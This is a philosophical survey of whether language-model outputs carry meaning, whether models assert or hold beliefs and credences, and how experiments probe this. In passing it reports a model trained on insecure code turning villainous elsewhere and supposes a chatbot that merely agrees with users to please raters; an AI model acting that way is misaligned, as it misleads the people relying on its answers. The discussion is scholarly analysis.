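If AI outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they seem meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker produced the text. They call the meaning readers attribute to it "ersatz meaning". Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model prints "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." They hold that, strictly, there is no fact about which kind of bat this sentence concerns. But the user takes it to be about the animal,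 because only that interpretation makes the sentence relevant and likely to teach her something true. She can gain knowledge from the output, though not by taking anyone's word for it.

This explains how one reader interprets one sentence, but it explains less clearly why the pretence works so well. If people read ant trails as English, they would not learn much about mammals. Reading a model's output by the rules of English, rather than those of some other possible language, reliably gives people true beliefs about many subjects, because the model learned from English text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a causal connection need not amount to meaning. Still, the rules of English connect the output with the facts, which is a reason to say that the output is in English.

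Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against inherited meaning by imagining a community whose language, English\*, has the same sentences as English but with wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that models are sensitive only to the statistics. But a photocopier is not sensitive to meaning either, and it would copy a page of English\* just as it copies a page of English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful because the machine preserves the meaning of what it copies. So a model's insensitivity to the difference between English and English\* can't by itself show that its outputs have inherited no meaning.

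### When speakers say what they did not intend

Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise for human speakers as well. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by a slip of the tongue. He has said something false, and would lose the point in a quiz, though he never intended to use the word "rats".

Implicit intentions don't easily account for this case. The thought that explains the speaker's words is about cats. If that thought determined the content, he would have said something true. If the convention for "rats" prevented it from doing so, he would have said nothing. Neither seems right. On Stone and Stojnić's account, the mind selects a word from its store, and the word has its conventional meaning. In the quiz, the speaker selected "rats". Sita selected the word for the animal, so their account gives the same result for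 her as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's.

In another of their examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but mistakenly sends the message to a nurse, who tests a patient. She can fairly say that she followed his instructions. It would be strange to tell her she had only imagined that the message had a meaning.

Stone and Stojnić support the view that the structure of the discourse settles a pronoun's reference with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even when he obviously meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić take this to show that a rule of English overrides the speaker's intention by matching "her" with the name in the same grammatical position. The evidence is delicate, since the sentence no longer sounds like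 a mistake when "her" is stressed. But if they are right, a model's pronouns can refer by the same kind of rule.

They compare a chatbot to a chess program. The program does not intend to follow the rules of chess, but its outputs are moves because its makers built it to conform to those rules. A critic could reply that people supply the intention to play when they set up the game. A similar objection applies to slips of the tongue, since the speaker in the quiz did at least intend to say something in English. His slip shows that a speaker need not intend the particular content he expresses, but not that there can be content where nobody intends anything.

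### From answers to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite view of models' intentions. They start from an everyday observation: if we ask ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and tells us that it is Paris. They then add that mental capacities come in networks, with connections such as these:

reliable correct answers → knowledge → belief

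answering → action → intention → goals

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions, believes things and acts on plans, a view they call the "Whole Hog Thesis".

They treat the arrows as evidence, not as definitions. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. Similarly, they think a thought experiment about a mindless system that behaves like a person shows only that our evidence could mislead us. Only a specific feature that minds require and models lack would defeat the evidence. Anyone who grants that a model answers questions but denies that it knows anything must also explain why he infers knowledge from answers when marking an exam.

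Cappelen and Dever defend the starting point by arguing that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them. If pressed, they would put our success rate well above 99%. Few people think their refrigerators have beliefs. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, fooled some people, but not for long. In one transcript, a company vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA called the exchange ridiculous after the chatbot had produced four sentences.

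However, people achieved this success rate when nearly everything that held a conversation was a person. It is weak evidence about a system that learned from enormous amounts of human writing to produce similar text, because such a system might give fluent answers with or without a mind. Cappelen and Dever reply that our judgments don't seem to depend on a thing's looks, since we readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. But a fiction writer can simply stipulate that a creature has a mind.

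Stone and Stojnić object that the book does not explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be, given what we know about how it works. The observation also supports the weaker conclusion that the printed sentence has its English meaning. "It printed a correct answer" describes what happened just as well as "It told us the answer" does, and it requires only that the sentence has that meaning.

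### Sleep-talk, parrots and reading aloud

Three cases in which people or animals produce words without the usual intentions help to test these theories.

Suppose Luis says "The train leaves at six" in his sleep. Like the sleeper who mutters his sister's name, he seems to have used real words without meeting Grice's conditions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this if a dreamed thought about a train led to the words, and Stone and Stojnić can accept it because Luis presumably selected the words from his mental store. The case is therefore evidence against requiring full Gricean intentions, but it does not decide between these two accounts.

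A parrot in the ticket office has learned to say "The tower is closed" from a guide. It has no thought about the tower, and it probably stores the phrase as one sound rather than as words it can reuse. Stone and Stojnić require the selection of linguistic items, so the parrot is a doubtful case for them. It is also a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They would presumably say that the phrase has only ersatz meaning, but they accept that photocopies are meaningful, and the parrot reproduces the guide's sentence much as a photocopier reproduces a page. The case is easier for Cappelen and Dever, because one or two questions will show that the parrot is not answering anybody.

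Suppose Ana reads a Swahili notice aloud for a visitor without understanding a word, and the visitor learns that the lift is out of order. Like Green's sentence about the dog, Ana's sentence surely had its ordinary meaning, although she had no thought about the lift and no Swahili words in her mental store. The obvious explanation is that she reliably passed on a sentence somebody else had written. Selecting words from a mental store may therefore be sufficient for meaning but not necessary.

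Like Ana with the notice, a model uses words that come from other people. But Ana had a complete sentence in front of her, whereas a model's new sentences need the "glue" that Lederman and Mahowald describe. The activations that distinguish word senses are some evidence that the model has this glue, because it must draw on these activations to continue a sentence sensibly.

### What an assertion requires

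Even if the model's sentence about the tower is meaningful, the model may not have asserted it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold in *AI assertion* that something can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They base the second condition on the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

On their view, a model that has only been through pretraining fails the first condition, because the function of its outputs is presumably to continue a text, and a false sentence can do that. A model that developers have fine-tuned for correctness, or for staying faithful to its sources, may meet the first condition but fails the second. If Ana keeps giving her groups wrong opening times, they can complain to her and stop trusting her, and she has reason to care. A user can complain to a chatbot too, and it will probably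 apologise, but this looks like a sanction only if the complaint leaves the chatbot worse off. A defender of chatbot assertion might point to ratings that developers use in later training, but those ratings change future weights, and it is unclear whether this sanctions the running copy that made the mistake.

Butlin and Viebahn also note that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy. If Luis has a chatbot draft an email that says the tour starts at nine, and he sends it, he has asserted that the tour starts at nine, even if he skimmed the draft and believes the start time is ten. His case is difficult for the view that the draft had no content before he sent it, since he did not supply the content himself. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that he intended to endorse whatever the email says in English, but then the email must say something in English for him to endorse.

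Companies also make statements through chatbots. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for what its website's chatbot had told consumers. The court rejected the practice's defence that the chatbot was a third party. A 2024 Canadian decision was similar. The law firm concludes that judges may treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. This fits the idea of proxy assertion, though a court can hold a company liable for harm without deciding who asserted what. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots create a further gap in responsibility, because the commitments people take on in speech are directed and interpersonal. For example, a patient who wants the speaker to justify what it told her may not be satisfied with compensation from a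 practice that never chose the words.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* treats assertion as an epistemic kind, a way of passing on knowledge within a shared inquiry. In the best cases, speakers care about getting things right for their listeners. The essay calls this attitude "discursive respect" and defines it as a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. It argues that current models cannot have this attitude and so cannot assert.

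The essay's argument for this depends on reciprocity. When two people cooperate and one shows the other discursive respect, the other ought to return it, or else she is free riding. If a model had discursive respect for us, we would owe it the same. The essay argues that we don't owe it this respect, and therefore that it has none for us.

Someone who thinks models already make assertions might answer that the inner attitude is irrelevant. An airport announcement gives passengers the same information whether an employee or a computer makes it, and they seem to learn from it in the same way. The essay replies that a reliable announcement without discursive respect passes on knowledge in a fundamentally different way from a person who gives her word. The difference is real, but the argument from reciprocity will not persuade anyone who believes that models cooperate, since they may also accept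 that we owe models some consideration as partners in conversation.

A future system might become liable to sanction without having any respect for its users. It would then meet Butlin and Viebahn's second condition but fail the essay's test. The disagreement between the two accounts may be partly verbal, since the essay concedes that its use of "assertion" rests partly on a decision about terminology. More declarative sentences would count as assertions in a wider sense of the word. Williams and Bayne propose the category of "proto-assertion" for chatbots, which avoids a simple yes or no on whether they assert.

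### Sharing what an assertion says

Suppose that the model asserts nothing. On the standard view, which separates content from force, its sentence can still say what Ana asserts. The main argument for this view, due to Frege and Peter Geach, concerns inferences such as this one:

1. If the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it is in France.
2. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
3. So the Eiffel Tower is in France.

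Someone who argues in this way asserts the second line but not the "if" clause in the first. Yet the inference is valid only if the clause and the second line have the same content. Otherwise it would equivocate, like an argument that moves from river banks to banks that hold money. Similarly, an actor playing a guide does not assert that the tower is in Paris when he says so, but an audience member who mutters "That's true" is agreeing with something.

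So a model that fails Butlin and Viebahn's conditions, or the essay's, can still share content with Ana. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this whole argument, because the person who uses the "if" clause has intentions, as do the actor and the playwright. The examples show that content does not require assertion, but they leave open whether it requires some other kind of intention.

Hanks rejects the standard view because he thinks predicating already commits the speaker. In his view, asserting that the tower is in Paris is a different type of act from asking whether it is, and the two share no neutral content. If the model commits itself to nothing, its output seems unable to share the content of Ana's assertion, however closely the words match.

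Hanks also has to explain "if" clauses and actors. He says that the actor predicates being in Paris of the tower, but that the context cancels the commitment that normally follows. The actor's act is therefore of the same type as Ana's. Critics object that cancelled predication looks much like the neutral content Hanks wanted to avoid. If predicating commits a speaker, someone who isn't committed hasn't predicated, and if it doesn't, the commitment is something extra, as Frege thought. Hanks can answer that an act may still be the same act without its usual consequences, as a vote is still a vote after officials annul the election.

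This defence works better for the actor than for the model. Cancellation removes the effects of an act that somebody has performed, and a model that cannot predicate has performed no such act. Even so, Hanks could allow that the model's sentence has the same English meaning as Ana's, because he explains sentence meaning through the acts that speakers use sentences to perform.

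## How a model's apparent beliefs are told apart

When Ana tells her group that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, she believes it. If some state inside a model explains why it answers questions about the tower so reliably, that state might be the same belief. But it might instead be the belief that people say the tower is in Paris, that users like the answer "Paris", or that "Paris" usually follows the words "The Eiffel Tower is in". Ana probably holds all of these beliefs, but they are different, since people could all say that the tower is in Paris and be wrong. So someone who is convinced that a model believes something still has to explain what makes its belief the one that Ana expressed.

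### Active judgments and standing beliefs

Ana still believes that the tower is in Paris when she is thinking about lunch. Chalmers calls such inactive beliefs "dispositional" and prefers "judgment" for a thought that is active at a given moment. In a neural network, he expects judgments to be in the activations and dispositional beliefs to be in the weights. If so, a model could believe that the tower is in Paris even when the model isn't running.

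What a model learns during a conversation doesn't fit this division neatly. Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that the tower's lifts are closed for repairs, discusses restaurants for a while, and then asks whether her group can reach the top without climbing stairs. If the chatbot takes the closure into account, the information was preserved in the text of the conversation and in numbers that the program stores for each earlier text token for use in later steps. The weights can't have preserved it, because they don't change after training. The stored information resembles a standing belief, except that it normally lasts only as long as the conversation.

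Standing beliefs are also hard to count. Chalmers points out that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which gives it infinitely many beliefs. Ana's brain presumably has no separate state for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris or penguins can fly", but she would agree with it if asked, and that may be all it takes to believe it. A model would agree too, so we shouldn't require a separate stored item for each belief in either case.

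### Who the believer would be

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss which entity a model's mental states would belong to, if it has any. One candidate is the model itself, the abstract function its weights define. Chalmers rejects this candidate because abstract functions don't change during a conversation and because the same model behaves very differently in different contexts. Another candidate is the hardware, but a company may process one message in a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once.

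That leaves the running copy (which Beckmann and Butlin call a "virtual instance"), the conversation, and the character the model plays. Services sometimes switch models mid-conversation, and Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same thing afterwards. He therefore chooses the conversation, or more exactly a "thread" of successive running copies, each taking over the conversational history from the one before.

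The choice matters if Ana and Luis are talking to the same model in separate conversations and the service then moves Ana's conversation to another model.

| Candidate believer | Do Ana and Luis talk to the same one? | Does it believe that the lifts are closed? | Does it survive the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | yes | no, they have not changed | no |
| The running copy | no | only Ana's | no |
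| The conversation | no | only Ana's | yes |
| The character | disputed | disputed | disputed |

Jonathan Birch rejects the idea of a lasting believer. He thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation with the next, and that this is too little to sustain a mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks the numbers the model stores for earlier text. In Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, the prediction that follows 100 text tokens draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to them, each carrying 128 numbers. They think these links are a reason to treat the running copy, rather than the conversation, as the believer, even when a service switches models, presumably because a different model can't use the first one's stored numbers and has to start again from the text.

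The size of these figures is a little misleading, because the weights and the transcript together determine the stored numbers, so a program could delete and recompute them. But Ana's beliefs might also be recoverable in principle from a complete record of her past, and that wouldn't show that she lacks them now. It matters more whether the stored numbers function as beliefs during the conversation.

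Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a user can reverse a model's apparent beliefs by telling it to play a villain. He thinks that if a single prompt can do this, the apparent belief is really a prediction about what suits the context. But Ana could also play a villain who thinks the tower is in London, and she would still believe it is in Paris. The model's behavior outside the role would be more revealing. If the model says the tower is in London while playing the villain, then drops the role and gives the user correct directions, the role hasn't replaced whatever the model relies on for directions.

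Some characters are stable enough to be candidates for holding beliefs themselves. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which developers trained a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and it began to behave like a villain in unrelated conversations. They take seriously both the view that the believer is a character within one running copy of the model and the view that it is a character the model takes on across many copies. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also argue that characters could plausibly have minds, against Birch, who thinks users merely project minds onto them.

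The choice of believer affects what counts as an inconsistency. Suppose one conversation yields "The lifts are closed" and another yields "The lifts are open". If the believer is the weights, its beliefs are contradictory, but if each running copy is a separate believer, two copies disagree, as two guides might. The choice matters much less for the sentence about the tower, because almost any running copy of a capable model will give the same location.

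### Interpreting a system from scratch

David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means if we knew everything about him as a physical system but nothing about his mind. Donald Davidson had earlier posed a similar problem in which the interpreter has only Karl's behaviour to go on, and Daniel Dennett later developed a related approach. These philosophers inspired interpretationism, the view that a person's beliefs are those they have according to the best interpretation of them as a whole. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds in Dennett and Davidson the bold idea that there is no gap between our best judgments about a person's beliefs and the truth about them, which would mean that an ideal interpreter could not be wrong about what someone believes.

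An interpreter needs a rule for choosing among the many theories that fit a person's behaviour. Under Davidson's principle of charity, we assume most of the person's beliefs are true. Under Lewis's version, we also credit people with the mistakes we would have made with their evidence and training. Suppose a model trained only on texts from 1800 says there are seven planets. Lewis's version gives us a direct reason to credit the model with that false belief, because anyone who had read only those texts would have believed the same.

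Charity doesn't always leave just one interpretation. Here are two for a chatbot that says the tower is in Paris:

- It believes that the tower is in Paris, and it wants to tell users the truth.
- It believes that users think the tower is in Paris, and it wants to agree with them.

Both interpretations predict that the chatbot will answer "Paris" when Luis asks. But if Luis says he thinks the tower is in Lyon and the chatbot corrects him, that is evidence against the interpretation on which it wants to agree with him. A defender of that interpretation could revise it to say that the chatbot wants to agree with people in general. This would explain the correction, but the theory would need further revision if the chatbot also rejects popular misconceptions. Goldstein and Lederman, whose view Beckmann and Butlin describe, require the beliefs and desires in a good interpretation to be fairly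 simple as well as predictive, which counts against a theory that needs repeated revision.

Two interpretations could remain equally simple and predictive after every test. Davidson thought there would then be no further fact about which is right. On this view, if only one of them credits the chatbot with Ana's belief, it is indeterminate whether she and the chatbot share it. But Ana's behaviour also fits the theory that she wants to agree with people in general. If we credit her with a belief about the tower, we need a reason not to credit a chatbot that behaves the same way. One possible reason is that developers rewarded the chatbot for pleasing its raters. Lewis's interpreter could use that fact, but Davidson's could not, because it isn't part of the chatbot's behaviour.

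Many philosophers doubt that being interpretable as believing something is enough for believing it. Chalmers avoids this dispute by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour makes it interpretable as believing that p. Ana also meets this condition, so she and the chatbot can share the quasi-belief that the tower is in Paris even if interpretationism is false. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of a flat. Congdon objects that ELIZA might have had them too, and says the important question is which quasi-beliefs are also beliefs.

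### Looking for the state itself

Representationalists think behaviour can't settle whether a model has a particular belief, because they take a belief to be an internal state that has content and guides behaviour. If Ana's chatbot gives an answer that takes account of the lifts being closed, an interpretationist may credit it with the belief that they are closed simply because this explains the answer. A representationalist also wants to find something in the network that represents the closure and helped to produce the answer.

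In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein compare models with several theories of what internal representation requires. They conclude that models have robust internal representations, arguing that some activations carry information about the world, affect the output, take part in sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. But beliefs must also combine with desires to produce action, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for stable dispositions to act in models suggestive but inconclusive.

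*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for a state to be belief-like. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** requires that most of what the state marks as true be true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. One reason to credit a model with beliefs is that true beliefs would explain its success. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this condition to Davidson's principle of charity, which also starts from obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room.

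To be coherent, a state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also treat rewordings alike and cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".

**Uniformity** requires that the same method of reading the model's internal state work for statements about cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic condition, because a model could represent truth differently for each subject, but we would then struggle to find out what it believed.

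**Use.** To count as a belief, a state must be one the model relies on to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers alter the state so that it marks "Umbrellas keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, this is some evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

These conditions help to exclude some of the nearby beliefs. A state that tracked whether sentences are widely believed, rather than whether they are true, could pass the accuracy test on settled questions, because most people are right about those. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that it could pass many coherence tests as well. Unsettled questions are more useful, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, on which hardly anyone has an opinion. A state that tracked popular opinion would mark both "The number is even" and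 "The number is odd" as not believed, but "It is even or odd" as believed. A state that tracked degrees of belief in the truth should instead give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1.

The four conditions can be used to test whether a state marks a sentence as true, but not to determine what the sentence means. If the model's "Paris" referred to a replica of the city on Twin Earth, the state could meet all four conditions and still differ in content from Ana's belief. Representationalists therefore also need a theory of reference, such as one based on chains of use or on a history of selection.

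Chalmers suggests that the familiar categories of belief and desire may be too crude for AI, and he proposes "generalized propositional attitudes". These include states, such as the mouse's map of places, that represent the world or set goals without being ordinary beliefs or desires. The proposal lets researchers describe a model's goals and its picture of the world without first deciding whether it has a mind. It also partly addresses Shanahan's (2022) worry in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words such as "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are. Ana and a model could then represent the same proposition as true even if only Ana's state counts as a belief. Whether they share a belief would depend on how alike two attitudes must be to count as the same.

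### Mrs T

In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Stephen Stich described a woman called Mrs T. The assassination of US President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her when she was young, and she often talked about it in later life. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death, she still replied "McKinley was assassinated" when asked what had happened to McKinley, but she could not say whether he was dead, and she no longer knew what an assassination was or what it was to die.

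Most people find it hard to accept that Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated. Her sentence and its connection with the events of 1901 were unchanged, but she had lost nearly everything that the sentence used to be connected with in her mind. This supports holism, the view that the content of one belief depends on many or all of the others.

An opponent of holism can accept that Mrs T had lost the belief and explain the loss differently. Perhaps believing that a man was assassinated requires the concept of death, which she no longer had. Her belief would then depend on one concept, but not on everything else she believed. Her words probably kept their public meaning, as Putnam's "elm" did, so what she said was still true even if she no longer believed it.

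A model could be in a similar position if it always completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" but answered other prompts by placing the tower in Germany, recommending a flight to Rome to see it, and agreeing that it might also be in London. The completed sentence could still be about Paris because of its history. But we would have little reason to credit the model with Ana's belief, because it would do nothing else that a believer does.

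Real failures are usually less complete. Chalmers mentions a model that researchers had edited to place the tower in Rome, but that still did not name the tower when they asked about towers in Rome. People miss consequences too, like the pupil who still has to work out 7 × 13. Missing an obvious consequence is therefore more serious than missing a remote one, and a failure that persists under every wording, as Mrs T's did, is more serious than one that disappears when someone rephrases the question.

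### How much overlap is enough

If every connection affects content, then Ana and her colleague do not share the belief that the tower is in Paris, because he knows what the tower weighs and she doesn't. The usual reply is that two people share a belief if their surrounding beliefs overlap enough. This avoids the absurd result, but we then have to say how much overlap is enough.

A fixed amount causes trouble. In the following invented case, there are ten relevant inferences, numbered 1 to 10, and two believers share a belief if they have at least seven of them in common:

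| Believer | Inferences it makes |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1–8 |
| The model | 2–9 |
| Luis | 3–10 |

Suppose two believers share a belief if they have at least seven inferences in common. Ana and the model have seven in common, and so do the model and Luis, but Ana and Luis have only six. Ana and the model would share a belief, as would the model and Luis, but Ana and Luis would not. Sameness of belief can't work like this, because if Ana's belief is the same as the model's, and the model's is the same as Luis's, then Ana's must be the same as Luis's. If the required number were eight, none of them would share the belief, and if it were six, all of them would, but a fourth believer could create the same problem. Stich preferred to say that believers are more or less similar, and that how similar they must be depends on the context.

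Another response is to require particular inferences instead of a certain number of them. Someone who believes that the tower is in Paris should deny that it is in London, and should use the belief when deciding where to go to see the tower. If she knows that Paris is in France, she should conclude that the tower is in France. Followers of Quine will object that there is no principled line between inferences that belong to a belief's content and facts that people happen to know. They may be right that the line is vague, but some cases are clear. Nobody needs to know the tower's weight to believe that it is in Paris, but Mrs T did need to know that people who are assassinated die.

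This response also helps with the most obvious difference between Ana and a model: Ana has seen the tower. A blind man who has never been to France can believe that the tower is in Paris, and if he says so, he agrees with Ana. So recognising the tower by sight is not one of the required inferences. A model can't lack the belief merely because it has never seen the tower, though it might lack it for other reasons.

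Overlap in surrounding beliefs matters less on an externalist view. If the history of the word "Paris" fixes what it refers to, the surrounding beliefs don't have to determine which city the belief is about. They only have to be good enough for the state to count as a belief rather than a phrase someone repeats without understanding.

### Tests of stability

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether language models filled in the same answer when only the wording changed. They used 328 paraphrased patterns for 38 relations, such as where someone was born. All the models they tested did poorly, though much better on some relations than on others. Those models were far less capable than today's, but the result still shows why a single correct answer is weak evidence of belief, since a model may have learned only one phrasing.

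In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the "reversal curse". They trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could not then answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and they gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The researchers also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on real celebrities. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it correctly named the child only 33% of the time.

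"A is the composer of B" and "The composer of B is A" seem to say the same thing. If a model had a single state with that content, one might expect it to answer both "Who composed B?" and "What did A compose?" But people also recall some things, such as the alphabet, more easily in one direction. The models' failure to reverse invented facts is more striking, because they were no more likely to produce the name they had learned than a random one. They could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the failure came from how they stored or retrieved what they had learned in training, not from a general inability to recognize that the sentences are equivalent.

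Later researchers reduced the problem by adding reversed versions of the text to the training data, and current chatbots can often get around it by searching the web or by listing possible answers and checking each one. These results are therefore mainly of historical interest, and the GPT-4 percentages don't indicate how often current models fail. But finding the answer by searching doesn't show that a chatbot already had a standing belief.

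Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report a more general test, published in September. They wanted to know whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could explain a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three areas:

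- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease;
- whether a certain player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles;
- whether one of two conditions in a social science experiment produced a higher average result.

For every case they gave each model 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the statement was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision j, the chance of "yes" depends on z like this:

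logit P(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), where βⱼ > 0 and logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

Requiring βⱼ to be positive ensures that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without such restrictions, a single number could fit almost any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder then estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

The predictions were good for the most capable models, with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, and guessing would score 0.5. The hidden number also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. The results were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number hardly improved the predictions, which suggests that one was enough.

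Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in different ways, such as a bet or a choice about screening. A bet that wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if he doesn't is worth accepting when the probability of disease is above 1 / (r + 1), which is one in three when r = 2. Screening has the same threshold if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often had a higher threshold for the bet than for screening. Effects like this had largely disappeared in the strongest model.

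The results are good evidence that capable models' answers to a question are consistent with one another, but the patient's details were in the prompt, so the models had no standing beliefs about him. They also wrote out their reasoning before each answer. The experiment therefore measured something closer to what Chalmers calls a judgment. It also doesn't completely settle the content of that judgment. If a model always estimated what a typical doctor would think about the patient and acted on that, a single number would predict its answers just as well.

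Another experiment by Smolin and Wilder bears on who the believer is. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and area. About half of the variation in answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two running copies of the same weights can thus read the same patient profile and reach different degrees of belief. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, so the copies also had a good deal in common. One would expect roughly the same of two doctors who trained together and then considered a patient separately.

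### From probable words to degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that it will rain is fairly sure that it will. The probabilities that a language model gives to possible next text tokens differ from credences because they are probabilities of strings, and many strings can express the same proposition. Keeling and Street discuss this difference in an earlier paper on attributing confidence to language models. They think it is plausible, but not established, that models have credences, and they worry that the usual methods of measuring credences may fail even if models have them.

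An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" with probability 0.72, with "the French capital" with probability 0.15, and with "France" with probability 0.08. Its credence that the tower is in Paris then seems to depend on which strings we count as saying so:

| Strings counted | Total probability |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.72 |
| "Paris" and "the French capital" | 0.87 |
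| "Paris", "the French capital" and "France" | 0.95 |

Stopping at 0.72 would make the model seem less confident merely because it has a second way to put the answer. But whether "the French capital" expresses the same proposition as "Paris" depends on the theory of propositions. If France had moved its capital to Lyon, the tower could be in Paris without being in the French capital, so on one reading the two sentences are true in different possible worlds. "France" is clearly a weaker answer than "Paris", but a model that prints it shows no doubt that the tower is in Paris, just as Ana shows none when she tells a visitor from Peru that the tower is in France.

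These probabilities would not be a credence even if the list of strings were right. Further training in a plainer style might raise the probability of "Paris" from 0.72 to 0.93 and lower those of the other two phrases, without changing what the model has learned about the tower. And if the prompt were the opening of a novel set in an alternative London, the model might give "London" a probability of 0.9, which would be a good prediction about the novel but no evidence that the model believes the tower is in London.

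With people, economists can get round the choice of words by paying for accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a scheme that pays someone who reports probability x an amount of 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If her credence is c, the payment she should expect is

c · [1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − c) · [1 − x²]

This is greatest when x = c, so she does best by reporting her real credence. But a model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether a model would care about the money. The bets in Smolin and Wilder's experiment were also hypothetical.

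Smolin and Wilder's method goes some way towards closing the gap between strings and propositions. "Accept the bet", "Recommend screening for CKD" and "0.3" are very different strings, so a hidden number that predicts all of them can't just be the probability of one form of words. Asking a model directly for a probability also worked well, and for the best models that one answer provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. The scale of the estimated degrees of belief is less certain than their pattern, because Smolin and Wilder fixed the scale by assuming that the probabilities a model reports are centred on its hidden number. If a model's reports were all too high, its estimated degrees of belief would be too high as well.

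If a model has a credence that the tower is in Paris, that credence can be lower than Ana's and still concern the same proposition. Similarly, one forecaster can be 60% sure that it will rain in Paris tomorrow while another is 90% sure of the same proposition.

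## Single beliefs in distributed representations

We normally assume that a person could forget where the Eiffel Tower is and keep the rest of her beliefs. In a neural network, training adjusts the same weights for facts about the tower, parrots and French grammar, so each weight helps to store many facts and each fact depends on many weights. Some philosophers have argued that a system with this kind of distributed storage has no beliefs at all.

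### Two facts in one matrix

Suppose that a very small network stores where two buildings are. A pair of numbers called a key stands for each building, and another pair called a value stands for each city:

| Fact | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 0) |
| The Colosseum is in Rome | (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) |

To store a fact, we multiply each number in the value by each number in the key, which gives a grid of four weights. Adding the grids for the two facts gives a single matrix:

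W = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

The network looks up a building's city by multiplying W by the building's key. For the tower, the top row gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for Paris. For the Colosseum, the result is (0, 1), the vector for Rome.

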